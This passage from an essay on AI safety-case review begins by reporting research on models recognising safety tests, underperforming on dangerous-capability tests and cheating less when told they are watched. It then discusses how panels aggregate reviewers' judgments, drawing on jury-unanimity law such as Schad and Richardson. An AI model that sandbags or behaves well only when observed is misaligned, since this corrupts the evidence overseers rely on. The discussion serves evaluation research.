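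Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic warned in its 2026 risk report that if a model can recognise tests, this could weaken evidence about alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic also warned that a model might underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, either because it was instructed to or by its own choice. The company intends to maintain "parallel lines of argument", but a reviewer would have to check whether those other lines also rely on tests that the model could recognise.

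A shared weakness matters even more when one argument supports another. In Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, one claim concerns the results of the alignment assessment, and the next is that the model cannot undermine that assessment. If the evidence for the second claim also came from tests that the model recognised, it could not resolve the doubt about the first. Evidence from real use is less affected by this problem, and METR based some of its confidence about the same model on weeks of public use without major incidents.

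Models are recognising tests more often. During one stage of training meant to improve the abilities of OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which it mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no test recognition to nearly the level of American ones within months. OpenAI says that recognition increases with each generation of models, and that inconsistent details can reveal even simulations based on real conversations.

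Recognising a test matters to the safety case only if it changes what the model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) described an experiment with a task on which Anthropic's Claude Fable models often cheat. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single task, but a reviewer should worry that the newer model behaved better when told its behaviour was being measured.

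A study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found the opposite. They compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations during real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases and only 5% to 23% of the real ones, but they did worse in the test by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They succeeded 61% of the time when they identified the test's purpose correctly, but 23% when they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. Test recognition can therefore make a model look either more dangerous or safer, and a reviewer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

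Counting how often a model mentions being tested may also miss most of the problem. Heidari and colleagues examined six models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. In every model, internal activity distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it thought it was being tested, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers contained such a sign. The test questions also differed from the conversations in subject and style, so the signal doesn't prove that the models understood they were in a test. Still, a reviewer can't assume that a model which doesn't mention a test hasn't noticed one.

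In the running example, for argument A, training on the proxy tasks already makes deliberate failure less likely. For B, the developer could measure how often the monitoring catches misuse in real traffic, or test the monitoring with a model trained to misbehave. If the reviewer still thought there was a 6% chance that the model had behaved deceptively in both sets of tests and was dangerous in use, the case would miss a 95% threshold no matter how many more tests of the same kind it passed.

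## When reviewers accept the case for different reasons

Two careful reviewers can check the arguments for the same shared assumptions and still disagree about which argument works. If both accept the top claim anyway, the panel has to combine their opinions into one finding, and that finding can depend on the method it uses.

### Patterns of agreement

In the simplest pattern, every reviewer accepts the same argument, A. They may disagree about argument B, but A gives each of them enough confidence in the top claim, so the finding can rely on A.

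In the running example, the biologist accepts argument A and the security specialist accepts argument B. It matters a great deal whether each rejects the other argument or just has no opinion about it. If neither has examined the argument the other accepts, they don't contradict each other, and if they trust each other's work, the panel has two good arguments. But if each has examined and rejected the argument the other accepts, they disagree about both.

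A reviewer may also accept the claim while finding neither argument sufficient on its own. Suppose the threshold is 95% and the reviewer has 85% confidence in each argument. If the arguments fail independently, the chance that both fail is 15% × 15% = 2.25%, which leaves 97.75% confidence in the claim, above the threshold. A panel that asked only whether each argument was sufficient would record a rejection.

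### Voting on the arguments or on the claim

Courts with several judges have a similar problem. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, describe three judges deciding a contract case. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge finds both. Another finds a valid contract but no breach, and the third finds a breach but no valid contract. So two of the three judges find a valid contract and two find a breach, but two also find the defendant not liable. The defendant loses if the court counts votes on each issue and wins if it counts votes on the outcome. Kornhauser and Sager call this the doctrinal paradox.

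List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, point out that the same thing can happen when any one of several premises is enough. Suppose the developer adds argument C, that only vetted customers will be able to use the model. In the table, the case supports the claim if at least one argument is sufficient.

| | A sufficient? | B sufficient? | C sufficient? | Claim supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
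| Reviewer 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reviewer 3 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | No | No | Yes |

All three reviewers accept the claim, but each argument for it is rejected by a majority of them. If the panel published the majority opinion on the claim and on each argument, it would contradict itself.

List and Pettit proved that this isn't only a fault of majority voting. They considered procedures that turn the members' yes-or-no judgements into judgements by the group, and set three conditions:

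- **Universal domain:** the procedure works for any combination of opinions, as long as each member's own opinions are rational.
- **Anonymity:** it doesn't matter which member holds which opinion.
- **Systematicity:** the group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and the rule is the same for every question.

No procedure that meets all three conditions can guarantee that the group will answer every question, never contradict itself and accept everything that follows from its answers. A panel therefore has to relax at least one of the conditions or do without at least one of these guarantees.

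The panel could give up systematicity by voting only on the arguments and deducing the answer about the claim from those votes. In the example in the table, it would then reject a case that every member would pass. It could give up anonymity by letting a lead reviewer settle any contradiction.

Giving up universal domain means relying on discussion to bring the members' opinions close enough together. According to List and Pettit, majority voting by an odd number of members gives consistent answers if the members can be placed in a single line so that, for every question, those who say yes are all at one end. Reviewers who differ only in how strict they are can be lined up from most lenient to strictest. The three reviewers in the table can't be lined up this way, because each accepts an argument that both others reject.

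The panel could also leave some questions unanswered. With four questions, List and Pettit's result guarantees consistency if the panel records only answers that more than three quarters of its members support, which here means all three reviewers. The panel would then record that the case supports the claim and give no answer on A, B or C. That record would be accurate, but it wouldn't help anyone decide later whether the approval still stood after attackers had broken the safeguards.

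*The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1993) recommends that judges discuss the problem openly and hold a "metavote" on which method to use. The judges would consider, among other things, how serious the consequences are and whether the outcome matters more than the reasons. A safety panel would do better to hold this vote before its members announce their opinions, because afterwards they would know which result each method produces.

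### Averaging the arguments or the claim

A panel can ask for probabilities instead of votes, but whether it accepts the case can still depend on the order in which it combines them. Suppose two reviewers each think that A and B would fail independently, and the panel weights their opinions equally.

| | Confidence in A | Confidence in B | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 98% | 30% | 98.6% |
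| Reviewer 2 | 30% | 98% | 98.6% |
| Average | 64% | 64% | 98.6% |

Each reviewer calculates the doubt about the claim as 2% × 70% = 1.4%. If the panel averages their confidence in the claim, it gets 98.6%. If it averages their confidence in each argument first, it gets 64% for A and 64% for B. The chance that both arguments fail is then 36% × 36%, or about 13%, so confidence in the claim is 87%. With a threshold of 95%, the case passes by the first method and fails by the second, although both methods use the same judgments from the reviewers.

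A theorem in Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* explains the difference. When two people agree that two events are independent, averaging their probabilities preserves that independence only if they also agree on how likely one of the events is, or if one person's opinion gets all the weight. Neither condition holds here. In the averaged opinion, A has a 36% chance of failing and A and B have a 1.4% chance of both failing, so if A fails, the chance that B also fails is only about 4%. The panel can keep the reviewers' agreement about the claim or their agreement that the arguments are independent, but not both.

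The dependence that averaging creates makes some sense. Reviewer 1 gave A a 2% chance of failing, and Reviewer 2 gave it 70%. If A did fail, an observer who had trusted them equally should then weight Reviewer 2's opinion 35 times as heavily as Reviewer 1's, and Reviewer 2 is confident in B. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a similar adjustment for two people who made different predictions about a horse race. Once the result is known, the person who thought it more likely deserves more weight.

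But this reasoning assumes that one reviewer is right about both arguments. There are two other possibilities:

| Whose doubts are right | Confidence in A | Confidence in B | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reviewer's | 98% | 98% | 99.96% |
| Only Reviewer 1's, about B | 98% | 30% | 98.6% |
| Only Reviewer 2's, about A | 30% | 98% | 98.6% |
| Both reviewers' | 30% | 30% | 51% |

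Averaging the reviewers' confidence in each argument first gives 87%, the same result as treating all four rows as equally likely. Averaging their confidence in the claim gives 98.6%, because it leaves out the rows in which both reviewers' doubts are right or neither's are. Almost all of the difference comes from the row in which both are right to doubt. If each reviewer is equally likely to be right about each argument, the case falls below 95% once the probability of that row exceeds about 8%.

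### Which order to use

Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, argue for starting with the basic questions. To estimate the probability of "rain or heat", a person would normally consider rain, heat and how the two are related. They suggest that a group should do the same, because agreement about the combined event may be "spurious" if the members disagree about the basic questions.

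The term "spurious unanimity" comes from the economist Philippe Mongin. *Spurious unanimity and the Pareto principle* (Mongin, 2005) describes a poor country where everyone wants a bridge to its richer neighbour. Some expect it to destroy the country's traditional way of life and would welcome that, while the others have conflicting reasons. Mongin argues that a policymaker is not obliged to follow a unanimous preference of this kind, but is not obliged to do the opposite either. *Disagreement Aversion* (Bommier, Fabre and colleagues, 2022) develops a model for decision-makers who want to treat such agreement more cautiously than agreement on the reasons.

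Averaging the reviewers' confidence in each argument first also lets the panel give more weight to whoever knows most about that argument. Suppose Reviewer 1 is the expert on A and Reviewer 2 on B, the arguments they each accept, and the panel gives the expert's opinion four times as much weight as the other reviewer's. Confidence in each argument rises to 84.4% and confidence in the claim to 97.6%, so the case passes. If each reviewer is instead the expert on the argument they reject, confidence in the claim is only 68.2%. Averaging the reviewers' confidence in the claim gives 98.6% in both cases, which is a serious weakness when panel members have different specialities.

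The main objection to starting with the arguments is that the panel may reject a claim that every member considers well supported. Neither reviewer in the example thinks that both arguments are weak. It is also unclear how far the panel should break the arguments down. Suppose A depends on two independent assumptions, one about the training and one about the red team. One reviewer is certain of the first and 50% confident in the second, and the other reviewer is the reverse. Each has 50% confidence in A, but averaging their confidence in each assumption first gives 75% × 75%, or about 56%. Dietrich and List acknowledge that no purely formal test identifies which questions are basic.

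Averaging reviewers' judgements of the claim itself uses everything each reviewer knows, including knowledge that doesn't fit under any argument. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) give the example of a policymaker whose experience justifies more confidence in a conclusion than the listed reasons do. They also describe a group in which one third would ease restrictions on abortion for the sake of equality, one third would do so for the sake of autonomy, and one third would not ease them. Those who would ease the restrictions may be much surer that they are unjust than of the principle that explains why. Reviewers of a new AI model are less likely to be surer of the conclusion than of the reasons for it, because a reviewer who has lost confidence in the tests and the safeguards usually has little other evidence that the model is safe.

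Bovens and Rabinowicz found in *Democracy and Argument* that voting on the premises is better for reaching the right answer for the right reasons, but voting on the conclusion is sometimes better for reaching the right answer regardless of the reasons.

A panel could also keep a range of probabilities instead of averaging, as Elkin and Wheeler propose in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, partly because standard methods don't preserve agreement about which evidence is irrelevant. In the example, the panel would report confidence of 30% to 98% in each argument and 98.6% in the claim. It would have to publish each reviewer's figures together, because a reader who saw only the two ranges couldn't rule out that a reviewer had 30% confidence in both arguments, and therefore 51% in the claim.

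The two calculations are most useful as a check. If both meet the threshold, the panel doesn't need to choose between them. If they lead to different decisions, as here, the panel should find out whether both reviewers' doubts could be justified, which neither average can show.

### Disagreement as evidence

Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a well-known example from the philosopher David Christensen. Two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 per person while the other gets $45. The disagreement gives each a reason to suspect a mistake, even though neither has found one. If they are equally good at arithmetic and saw the same bill, it would be odd for either to assume that the other is wrong.

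Reviewers who disagree about an argument can ask each other for their reasons, which is better than suspecting a mistake. Suppose Reviewer 2 rejects A because the testing software cut off the model's long answers, so the model may have failed proxy tasks it could actually do. Reviewer 1 didn't know this, and should now consider directly whether it defeats A.

If Reviewer 1 finds the objection convincing and lowers confidence in A to 30%, confidence in the claim falls from 98.6% to 51%, because Reviewer 1 already doubted B. So a reviewer can have good reason to withdraw approval after talking to a colleague who also approved the case. But the developer might instead show that the software cut off only a few answers, none of which mattered. Reviewer 2 might then accept A as well as B and become more confident in the claim.

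Agreement is evidence too, and it can justify more confidence than any individual had. In another of Christensen's examples, a doctor is 97% confident about the dose of a drug and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident about the same dose. Averaging the two figures would lower the doctor's confidence slightly, but the colleague's agreement seems a reason to raise it. That reason is weaker if both doctors looked up the dose in the same table, because a misprint would have misled them both.

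Unanimous confidence can even disappear when people share what they know. Elkin and Pettigrew note that each member of a group may have private evidence that strongly supports a claim, while their combined evidence refutes it. The two reviewers would be in nearly this position if Reviewer 1 knew of a flaw in the safeguards and Reviewer 2 knew of a flaw in the ability tests.

### Different information, expertise and standards

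How much a disagreement should change a reviewer's mind depends on its cause. A difference in information should usually have the largest effect, and reviewers can resolve it by sharing what they know. If confidentiality prevents this, a reviewer who has seen less should give more weight to the judgment of one who has seen everything. Elkin and Pettigrew make the same point about the head of an intelligence agency who reads every report while each officer sees only some. If the head shares the officers' starting beliefs and has all their evidence, the head can reasonably decide alone. But a reviewer who saw unredacted material only about the safeguards has no such advantage in judging the ability tests.

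Reviewers should give more weight to a colleague's opinion of an argument when that colleague has the relevant expertise. A security specialist who can't follow a biologist's objection to the proxy tasks can still treat it as a reason to be less confident in argument A. The biologist's opinion of the monitoring deserves less deference, and so does any confident overall verdict that depends on that opinion. The panel should therefore identify which part of the case each opinion concerns before deciding how much weight to give it.

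A difference in standards shouldn't change a reviewer's confidence. Suppose two reviewers both have 92% confidence in A, but one requires 90% and the other 95%. They agree about the evidence but disagree about how much doubt is acceptable. More testing might raise their confidence in A above both thresholds, but averaging their opinions wouldn't settle what the threshold should be. Whoever makes the release decision should set it for the whole panel. That person should also define "significant risk" if one reviewer includes minor injuries and the other counts only catastrophes, because the two are assessing different claims.

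Some reviewers will still disagree after they have shared their evidence and settled on a standard. Philosophers who favour equal weight would have each reviewer move their confidence halfway towards that of an equally competent colleague, but the result again depends on whether the reviewer does this before or after combining the arguments. If Reviewer 1 moves halfway on each argument and still considers the arguments independent, confidence in the claim drops to 87%. If Reviewer 1 moves halfway on the claim itself, nothing changes, because Reviewer 2 has the same confidence in it.

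### Getting the reasons before the verdict

The Delphi method, which Barrett and colleagues tried with copies of a language model, can reveal these differences before anyone defends a verdict in public. For a case with alternative arguments, reviewers should first give their confidence in A, in B and in the claim, estimate how likely A and B are to fail together, and explain their reasons. A facilitator would circulate these answers without names, so that reviewers could respond to objections before revising their figures.

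The reviewers need to see each other's reasons. If they saw only that the average for A was 64%, both might move towards it without learning that the testing software had cut off answers. If they saw only the average for the claim, they would find no disagreement to discuss. Convergence is also a poor measure of success, because people may change their figures to avoid standing out. *Should We Aim for Consensus?* argues that a persistent minority improves scientific deliberation, and that a good procedure should encourage accurate reports of who agrees and who doesn't.

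Earthquake specialists have developed a more thorough procedure. In the 1980s, two major studies estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. Their average results differed significantly, and so did the opinions of the experts within each study. In response, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and an industry research institute sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). The committee's method is now also called SSHAC. The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) contains the current instructions.

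The method has four levels, with Level 1 the simplest and cheapest. A Level 3 study has three workshops:

1. The participants identify the important issues and the available data. Resource experts explain the data without arguing for a particular interpretation.
2. Proponent experts present competing models and defend them against questions.
3. The team responsible for the final assessment presents preliminary models and hazard calculations, and receives feedback on which choices affect the result most.

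Between the second and third workshops, that team builds a model meant to represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", which means the best-supported estimates, the spread around them and the less likely values that the evidence still allows. The team weights each candidate model by how well the evidence supports it, not by how many experts support it, and records why. A separate peer review panel follows the study while it is in progress, so it can object to a missing model before the team has finished.

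For the two reviewers, the method would treat the four rows of possible doubts as competing interpretations. Reviewer 1 would explain the objection to B, Reviewer 2 would explain the objection to A, and a separate team would decide how likely each was to be right. If the team put the probability that both were right at 5%, confidence in the claim would be about 96.3% and the case would pass. At 15%, confidence would be about 91.7% and the case would fail. The team would still be using judgement to set these probabilities, but other people could see its reasons and challenge them.

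The full procedure needs far more time than the few days SecureBio had for OpenAI's Astra model. A small panel with a week could still follow the same order, agreeing on the evidence, hearing the best objection to each argument and assigning weights before anyone votes. It could also ask one person outside the panel to check that the panel had not dropped an objection just because the reviewer who raised it accepted the claim anyway.

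## What jurors must agree on

Criminal courts have long dealt with groups that reach the same conclusion for different reasons. In the United States, jurors who return a unanimous guilty verdict generally have to agree only on the elements of the crime, which are the facts the prosecution must prove to convict. They can disagree about the means, which are the different ways one of those facts can come about.

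The U.S. Supreme Court's *Richardson v. United States* (1999) illustrates the difference with an imaginary law against bank robbery. The prosecution has to prove five elements: that the robber took something, that it was property, that a bank owned it, that the robber took it from a person, and that the robber used or threatened force to get it. If some jurors think the robber threatened the cashier with a knife and the others think it was a gun, they can still convict, because all twelve agree that the robber threatened force.

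### Proof of every element and unanimous verdicts

The Supreme Court held in *In re Winship* (1970) that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt of every fact necessary to constitute the crime. The standard applies to each element, so a juror who is certain of four elements of the bank robbery but has a reasonable doubt about the fifth must vote to acquit. The elements of a crime are therefore like complementary arguments in a safety case, while the different means of satisfying an element are like alternative arguments.

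Until the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), two states did not require all jurors to agree even on the verdict. Ten of the twelve jurors at Evangelisto Ramos's trial found him guilty of a serious crime, and Louisiana sentenced him to life in prison without parole. In the other 48 states and in federal courts, the two votes to acquit would have prevented a conviction. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the constitutional right to a jury trial requires a unanimous verdict for serious crimes, in state as well as federal courts. The decision replaced a fractured 1972 ruling that had let states accept non-unanimous verdicts, as Howe explains in *With debate over adherence to precedent, justices scrap nonunanimous jury rule*.

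*Ramos* concerned how many jurors must vote to convict, not how much they must agree on. The Court had considered that second question 29 years earlier.

### Schad v. Arizona

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Schad v. Arizona* (1991) began with a killing in 1978. A highway worker found the body of Lorimer Grove, a 74-year-old man strangled with a rope. Grove had left home eight days earlier in his new Cadillac. Police in Utah later arrested Edward Schad, who was driving the Cadillac and had two of Grove's credit cards. More of Grove's belongings were in an abandoned car that Schad had rented.

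The prosecutor argued two theories of first-degree murder. In premeditated murder, the killer intends to kill and has thought about it beforehand. In felony murder, someone dies during another serious crime, here robbery, whether or not the robber intended a death. Schad's lawyers replied that the evidence proved at most that he was a thief. The judge told the jurors that all twelve had to agree on the verdict, but did not say that they had to agree on a theory. They convicted Schad, and the judge sentenced him to death. The verdict did not show which theory each juror accepted. Six could have believed that he planned the killing but did not rob Grove, while the other six believed that he robbed Grove but did not plan the killing.

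The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four, but no explanation had majority support. Justice David Souter, writing for a plurality of four, argued that requiring unanimity would not have helped Schad, because his jurors had unanimously agreed that he murdered either with premeditation or during a robbery, which was all Arizona law required. Arizona's courts had ruled that this was a single crime with a single mental element, which either theory could satisfy. Souter therefore asked whether the Constitution allowed Arizona to define a crime that way.

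Courts had long accepted disagreement among jurors about physical acts. In 1898 the Supreme Court upheld a murder conviction on a charge that the victim died by both shooting and drowning, because it did not matter which had caused the death. Souter saw no reason to treat states of mind differently. But he thought a state could not go so far as to create an offence called "Crime" and convict people on any mixture of findings about embezzlement, reckless driving, murder and littering.

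Souter did not think that any single test could locate the limit. He asked whether the definition was fundamentally fair and rational, starting from a presumption that the legislature had chosen properly, and then considered two kinds of evidence:

- **History and current practice.** Under English common law, an intent to kill and an intent to commit a felony were both forms of "malice aforethought", the mental element of murder. Pennsylvania put premeditated killing and killing during a robbery into one offence in 1794, and most states still did so. A "freakish" definition with no such precedents would be easier to challenge.
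- **Moral equivalence.** If either of two states of mind is enough for the same crime, they should be about equally blameworthy. Souter did not claim that every felony murder is as bad as a planned one. It was enough that people could reasonably think so of a robber who kills with complete indifference to the victim's life.

Justice Antonin Scalia supplied the fifth vote, but he relied on history alone. He thought a practice as old as the common law, and still followed in most states, could not violate due process. He also considered some rule of this kind indispensable if verdicts have to be unanimous. He gave the example of a woman's charred body found in a burned house, with ample evidence that the defendant had set out to kill her. Six jurors think he strangled her and started the fire by accident as he fled, and six think he left her unconscious and set the fire to kill her. Scalia thought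 it would be absurd to free him because of that disagreement.

However, Scalia did not accept that moral equivalence justified combining the two theories. A prosecutor could not charge someone with assaulting either X on Tuesday or Y on Wednesday, even if the two assaults were equally wrong. The jurors would be relying on different events, and each event might have convinced no more than six of them. In the burned house example, all twelve hold the defendant responsible for the same death. Schad's case falls between these two examples because his jurors agreed about a single death but possibly about little else. Scalia wrote that without the history he might well have joined the dissent.

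Justice Byron White wrote that dissent for four justices. He agreed that jurors need not decide whether a burglar forced a window with a screwdriver or a crowbar, since the tool is not an element of burglary. But he argued that premeditated murder and felony murder shared no element except the killing. Premeditated murder required malice and premeditation, while felony murder required a robbery and did not require the defendant to be the killer. Possibly no more than six jurors had accepted any one of these other elements. The sentencing judge then found that Schad had intended to kill, a claim the jury might have rejected.

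Souter replied that the sentencing problem affected only the death sentence, not the conviction. He also objected that White's rule would go too far. Arizona's statute mentioned "wilful, deliberate or premeditated" killing, so jurors would presumably have to return a separate finding on each adjective. This is a fair objection to treating every "or" in a statute as a division between crimes, but it does not show that premeditation and robbery are as similar as three near-synonyms. Souter had to rely on history and his moral comparison to show that.

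Souter held only that the Constitution did not require separate verdict forms for cases with both theories. He did not discourage courts from using them, and he noted that Arizona's supreme court had recommended them.

### Richardson v. United States

Eight years later, the Court did require jurors to agree on details. Eddie Richardson ran a Chicago street gang that sold heroin and cocaine. Prosecutors charged him with running a "continuing criminal enterprise", an offence with a minimum sentence of 20 years. They had to prove, among other things, a "continuing series of violations" of the drug laws, which the Court assumed meant at least three. The trial judge told the jurors they had to agree that Richardson had committed at least three drug offences, but did not have to agree on which three.

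That instruction would have let jurors convict while agreeing on very little. Suppose the prosecution alleges twelve drug sales, and the jurors split into four groups of three, with each group convinced of three sales that no other group accepts. All twelve jurors would agree that there were at least three sales, but each sale would have convinced only three of them.

The U.S. Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that each violation was an element, so the jurors had to agree on which ones Richardson had committed. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that a "violation" is conduct that breaks the law, and that juries traditionally have to be unanimous about whether someone has broken the law. He noted that the drug laws had about 90 numbered sections, covering conduct from removing a label to endangering life while making drugs. He also warned that if the jurors did not have to discuss each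 incident, they could convict Richardson while disagreeing widely about what he had done, or infer his guilt from his bad reputation.

The Government argued that the crime was the drug business as a whole, and that requiring agreement on each violation would make the crime too hard to prove. The majority did not think these arguments outweighed the risk of unfairness. It sent the case back to the lower court to consider whether the mistaken instruction had been harmless.

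*Richardson* did not overrule *Schad*. In *Schad*, the justices had to accept Arizona's interpretation of its own law and could decide only whether that law was constitutional. In *Richardson*, they were interpreting a federal statute and could choose the reading that avoided the constitutional problem. The decisions therefore leave open whether Congress or a state could write a law that expressly allows the instruction Richardson's judge gave the jury.

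### Later decisions

Several states have passed such laws for the repeated sexual abuse of children. Under the Texas version, enacted in 2007, jurors must agree that the defendant committed two or more acts of abuse over at least 30 days, but they do not have to agree on which acts. Legislators acted because a young child may be able to describe repeated abuse without being able to separate one occasion from another.

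A Texas jury convicted John David Trice under this law, and his lawyer has asked the Supreme Court to review it. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Biggs (2026) argues that the law contains the same instruction that the Court rejected in *Richardson*, and that since *Ramos* the right to unanimity also binds the states. He also argues that the practice has no long history to support it, because California's law, the first of this kind, took effect only in 1990.

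Texas answers that *Ramos* is irrelevant because the state already required unanimous verdicts. In *Respondent's Brief in Opposition*, Paxton, Webster and colleagues (2026) point out that the Texas law at the time of the offence drew on six related criminal provisions rather than some 90 varied ones, and that the *Richardson* majority itself distinguished state laws on child abuse. They also cite a 2024 decision of Hawaii's supreme court and the 2025 edition of a leading treatise on criminal procedure, which both conclude that *Ramos* did not change which findings must be unanimous.

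Texas has the better argument about *Ramos*, which was about two jurors who voted to acquit. Biggs has the better argument about history. Paxton and colleagues concede that it is hard to trace the Texas law to the common law, and history was the only ground that all five justices in the *Schad* majority accepted. Biggs also mentions a juror who told the court the day after the verdict that she was still undecided. Her statement may be a reason to worry about her vote, but it doesn't show that the jurors disagreed about which acts took place.

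Texas at first chose not to respond to the petition. According to the docket of the U.S. Supreme Court's *John David Trice, Petitioner v. Texas* (2026), the Court asked for a response on 26 May 2026, and Texas filed its brief on 24 July.

In July 2026 a divided Ohio Supreme Court held that a jury can convict on several identically worded charges even if the judge's instructions do not tie each charge to particular conduct, as Quinlan (2026) reported in *Ohio Justices Say Juries Can Sort Out Carbon-Copy Counts*.

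### When one of the grounds fails

A jury normally returns a general verdict, which is just "guilty" or "not guilty". If an appeal court later finds a flaw in one of the prosecution's grounds, it can't tell whether the jurors relied on that ground.

At Schad's first trial, prosecutors argued premeditation, murder during a robbery and murder during a kidnapping, but the judge did not explain to the jurors what the law means by robbery or kidnapping. Arizona's supreme court overturned the conviction because the jurors might have relied on one of the theories the judge had failed to explain.

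Federal courts distinguish between a ground that is wrong in law and one that merely lacks evidence. In *Yates v. United States* (1957), prosecutors accused leaders of the Communist Party in California of conspiring both to advocate the violent overthrow of the government and to organise a party that advocated it. The Supreme Court interpreted "organise" as founding the party, which had happened too long before the indictment to be prosecuted. The jury might have convicted on that ground alone, so the Court set the convictions aside.

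The Court reached the opposite result in *Griffin v. United States*, less than six months after *Schad*. Prosecutors had charged Diane Griffin with a conspiracy to obstruct both the tax authorities and the Drug Enforcement Administration. The evidence connected her only with the plan against the tax authorities, but the judge let the jury convict her on either ground. The Court upheld the verdict. Scalia explained that jurors are well equipped to judge evidence, though not to recognise that a theory is legally wrong, so a court can assume that they did not rely on a ground that lacked sufficient evidence.

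The assumption is reasonable when there is almost no evidence for a ground. It is weaker when there is some evidence but an appeal court, after careful analysis, finds it insufficient, because a juror could easily have made the same mistake as the prosecutor. *Yates*, by contrast, can undo a conviction that the jury would have reached anyway. The Court therefore confirmed in *Hedgpeth v. Pulido* (2008) that a conviction can survive if such an error was harmless.

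Washington State does not make the assumption in *Griffin*. Its supreme court explained the rule in *State v. Ortega-Martinez* (1994), a rape case in which the prosecution relied on two alternative means. If each means put to the jury had sufficient evidence, the jurors do not have to state which one they agreed on. If one did not, the conviction stands only if the jurors specifically indicated that they all relied on a means that did.

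Suppose a prosecutor argues both premeditation and robbery, and an appeal court finds strong evidence of premeditation but too little of robbery. A federal court would uphold a general verdict of guilty, but a Washington court would overturn it. Prosecutors in Washington therefore have a reason to drop a weak theory before the jury hears it, or to ask for a verdict form that records which theory the jurors accepted.

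Washington's court justifies the rule by inferring that when there is sufficient evidence for every means, the jurors did agree on one of them. This inference is the least convincing part of its reasoning, because good evidence for two means makes each a permissible basis for a verdict but also makes it easier for jurors to split between them. The rule does guarantee that every juror had a ground that a reasonable person could accept, which is valuable even if the jurors didn't agree.

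### English and Californian rules

English courts can require more agreement about the facts behind an element. In *R v Brown* (1984), prosecutors accused the defendant of inducing people to invest by making several false statements, any one of which could have been enough for a conviction. The Court of Appeal held that the jurors all had to find that the same false statement had been made and had induced the investment. Six jurors could not rely on a false claim about profits while the other six relied on a false claim about the company's assets.

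Judges call this instruction a *Brown* direction. After the jurors have tried to reach unanimity, English law allows a majority verdict of at least ten of the twelve, and those ten must agree on the same statement. An English verdict may therefore need fewer votes than an American one but closer agreement among the jurors who cast them.

Later English decisions limited the rule. In *R v Giannetto* (1997), prosecutors alleged that a man had either murdered his wife himself or got someone else to do it. The Court of Appeal held that the jurors did not have to agree on which, because he was guilty of murder in either case. So English judges also have to decide which differences matter, and they need to give a *Brown* direction in only a minority of trials.

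California's civil courts require much less agreement. Three quarters of the jury, or nine of twelve jurors, can return a verdict. The jury often answers a series of questions, such as whether the defendant was negligent and whether the negligence caused the harm. The California Supreme Court held in *Resch v. Volkswagen of America* (1984) that any nine jurors can decide each question, even if they are not the same nine each time.

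A plaintiff may therefore win even if few jurors think the plaintiff should. If three of twelve jurors reject negligence and a different three reject causation, only six accept both. The table extends this example to a case where the plaintiff needs a "yes" to four questions.

| Question | Jurors who answer no | Votes for yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 4, 5 and 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 7, 8 and 9 | 9 |
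| 4 | 10, 11 and 12 | 9 |

The plaintiff wins every question even though each juror has rejected something essential to the claim, which is an extreme form of the doctrinal paradox. The rule has a practical advantage, because requiring the same nine jurors to agree throughout would produce more deadlocks and stop jurors who lost an early vote from influencing later answers. A civil case also normally decides who pays for a loss, and the plaintiff only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

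### The dispute over elements and means

Critics argue that judges have no principled way to distinguish elements from means. The attempt they discuss most often comes from *United States v. Gipson* (1977), which concerned a law against receiving, concealing, storing, bartering, selling or disposing of a stolen vehicle. The appeal court sorted these six acts into two "distinct conceptual groupings", which it called housing and marketing. Jurors had to agree on the group but not on the act within it.

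Shirley Abrahamson, a judge in Wisconsin, pointed out that all six acts could equally form one group, trafficking in stolen vehicles. Hayden Trubitt made the same criticism in *Patchwork Verdicts* (1983), an article on jurors who convict for different reasons. A court can nearly always find a description general enough to cover both sides of a disagreement, or specific enough to separate them. "He threatened force" covers both the knife and the gun, and "he committed a crime" is general enough to cover even embezzlement and littering. The *Schad* plurality accepted this criticism and rejected the *Gipson* test, although its own appeal to fairness and rationality is hardly more definite.

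The distinction also depends on who writes the law. Oregon's supreme court did not follow the majority of states on first-degree murder, so jurors there could face a different rule from jurors in Arizona for the same conduct. In Iowa, burglary jurors need not agree on whether the defendant broke into a building or a vehicle, because its courts treat the location as a means. A legislature could presumably make the location an element by listing burglary of a building and of a vehicle as separate crimes. In his dissent, White objected to this dependence on labels because it lets a state reduce what jurors must agree on by putting several patterns of conduct under one heading.

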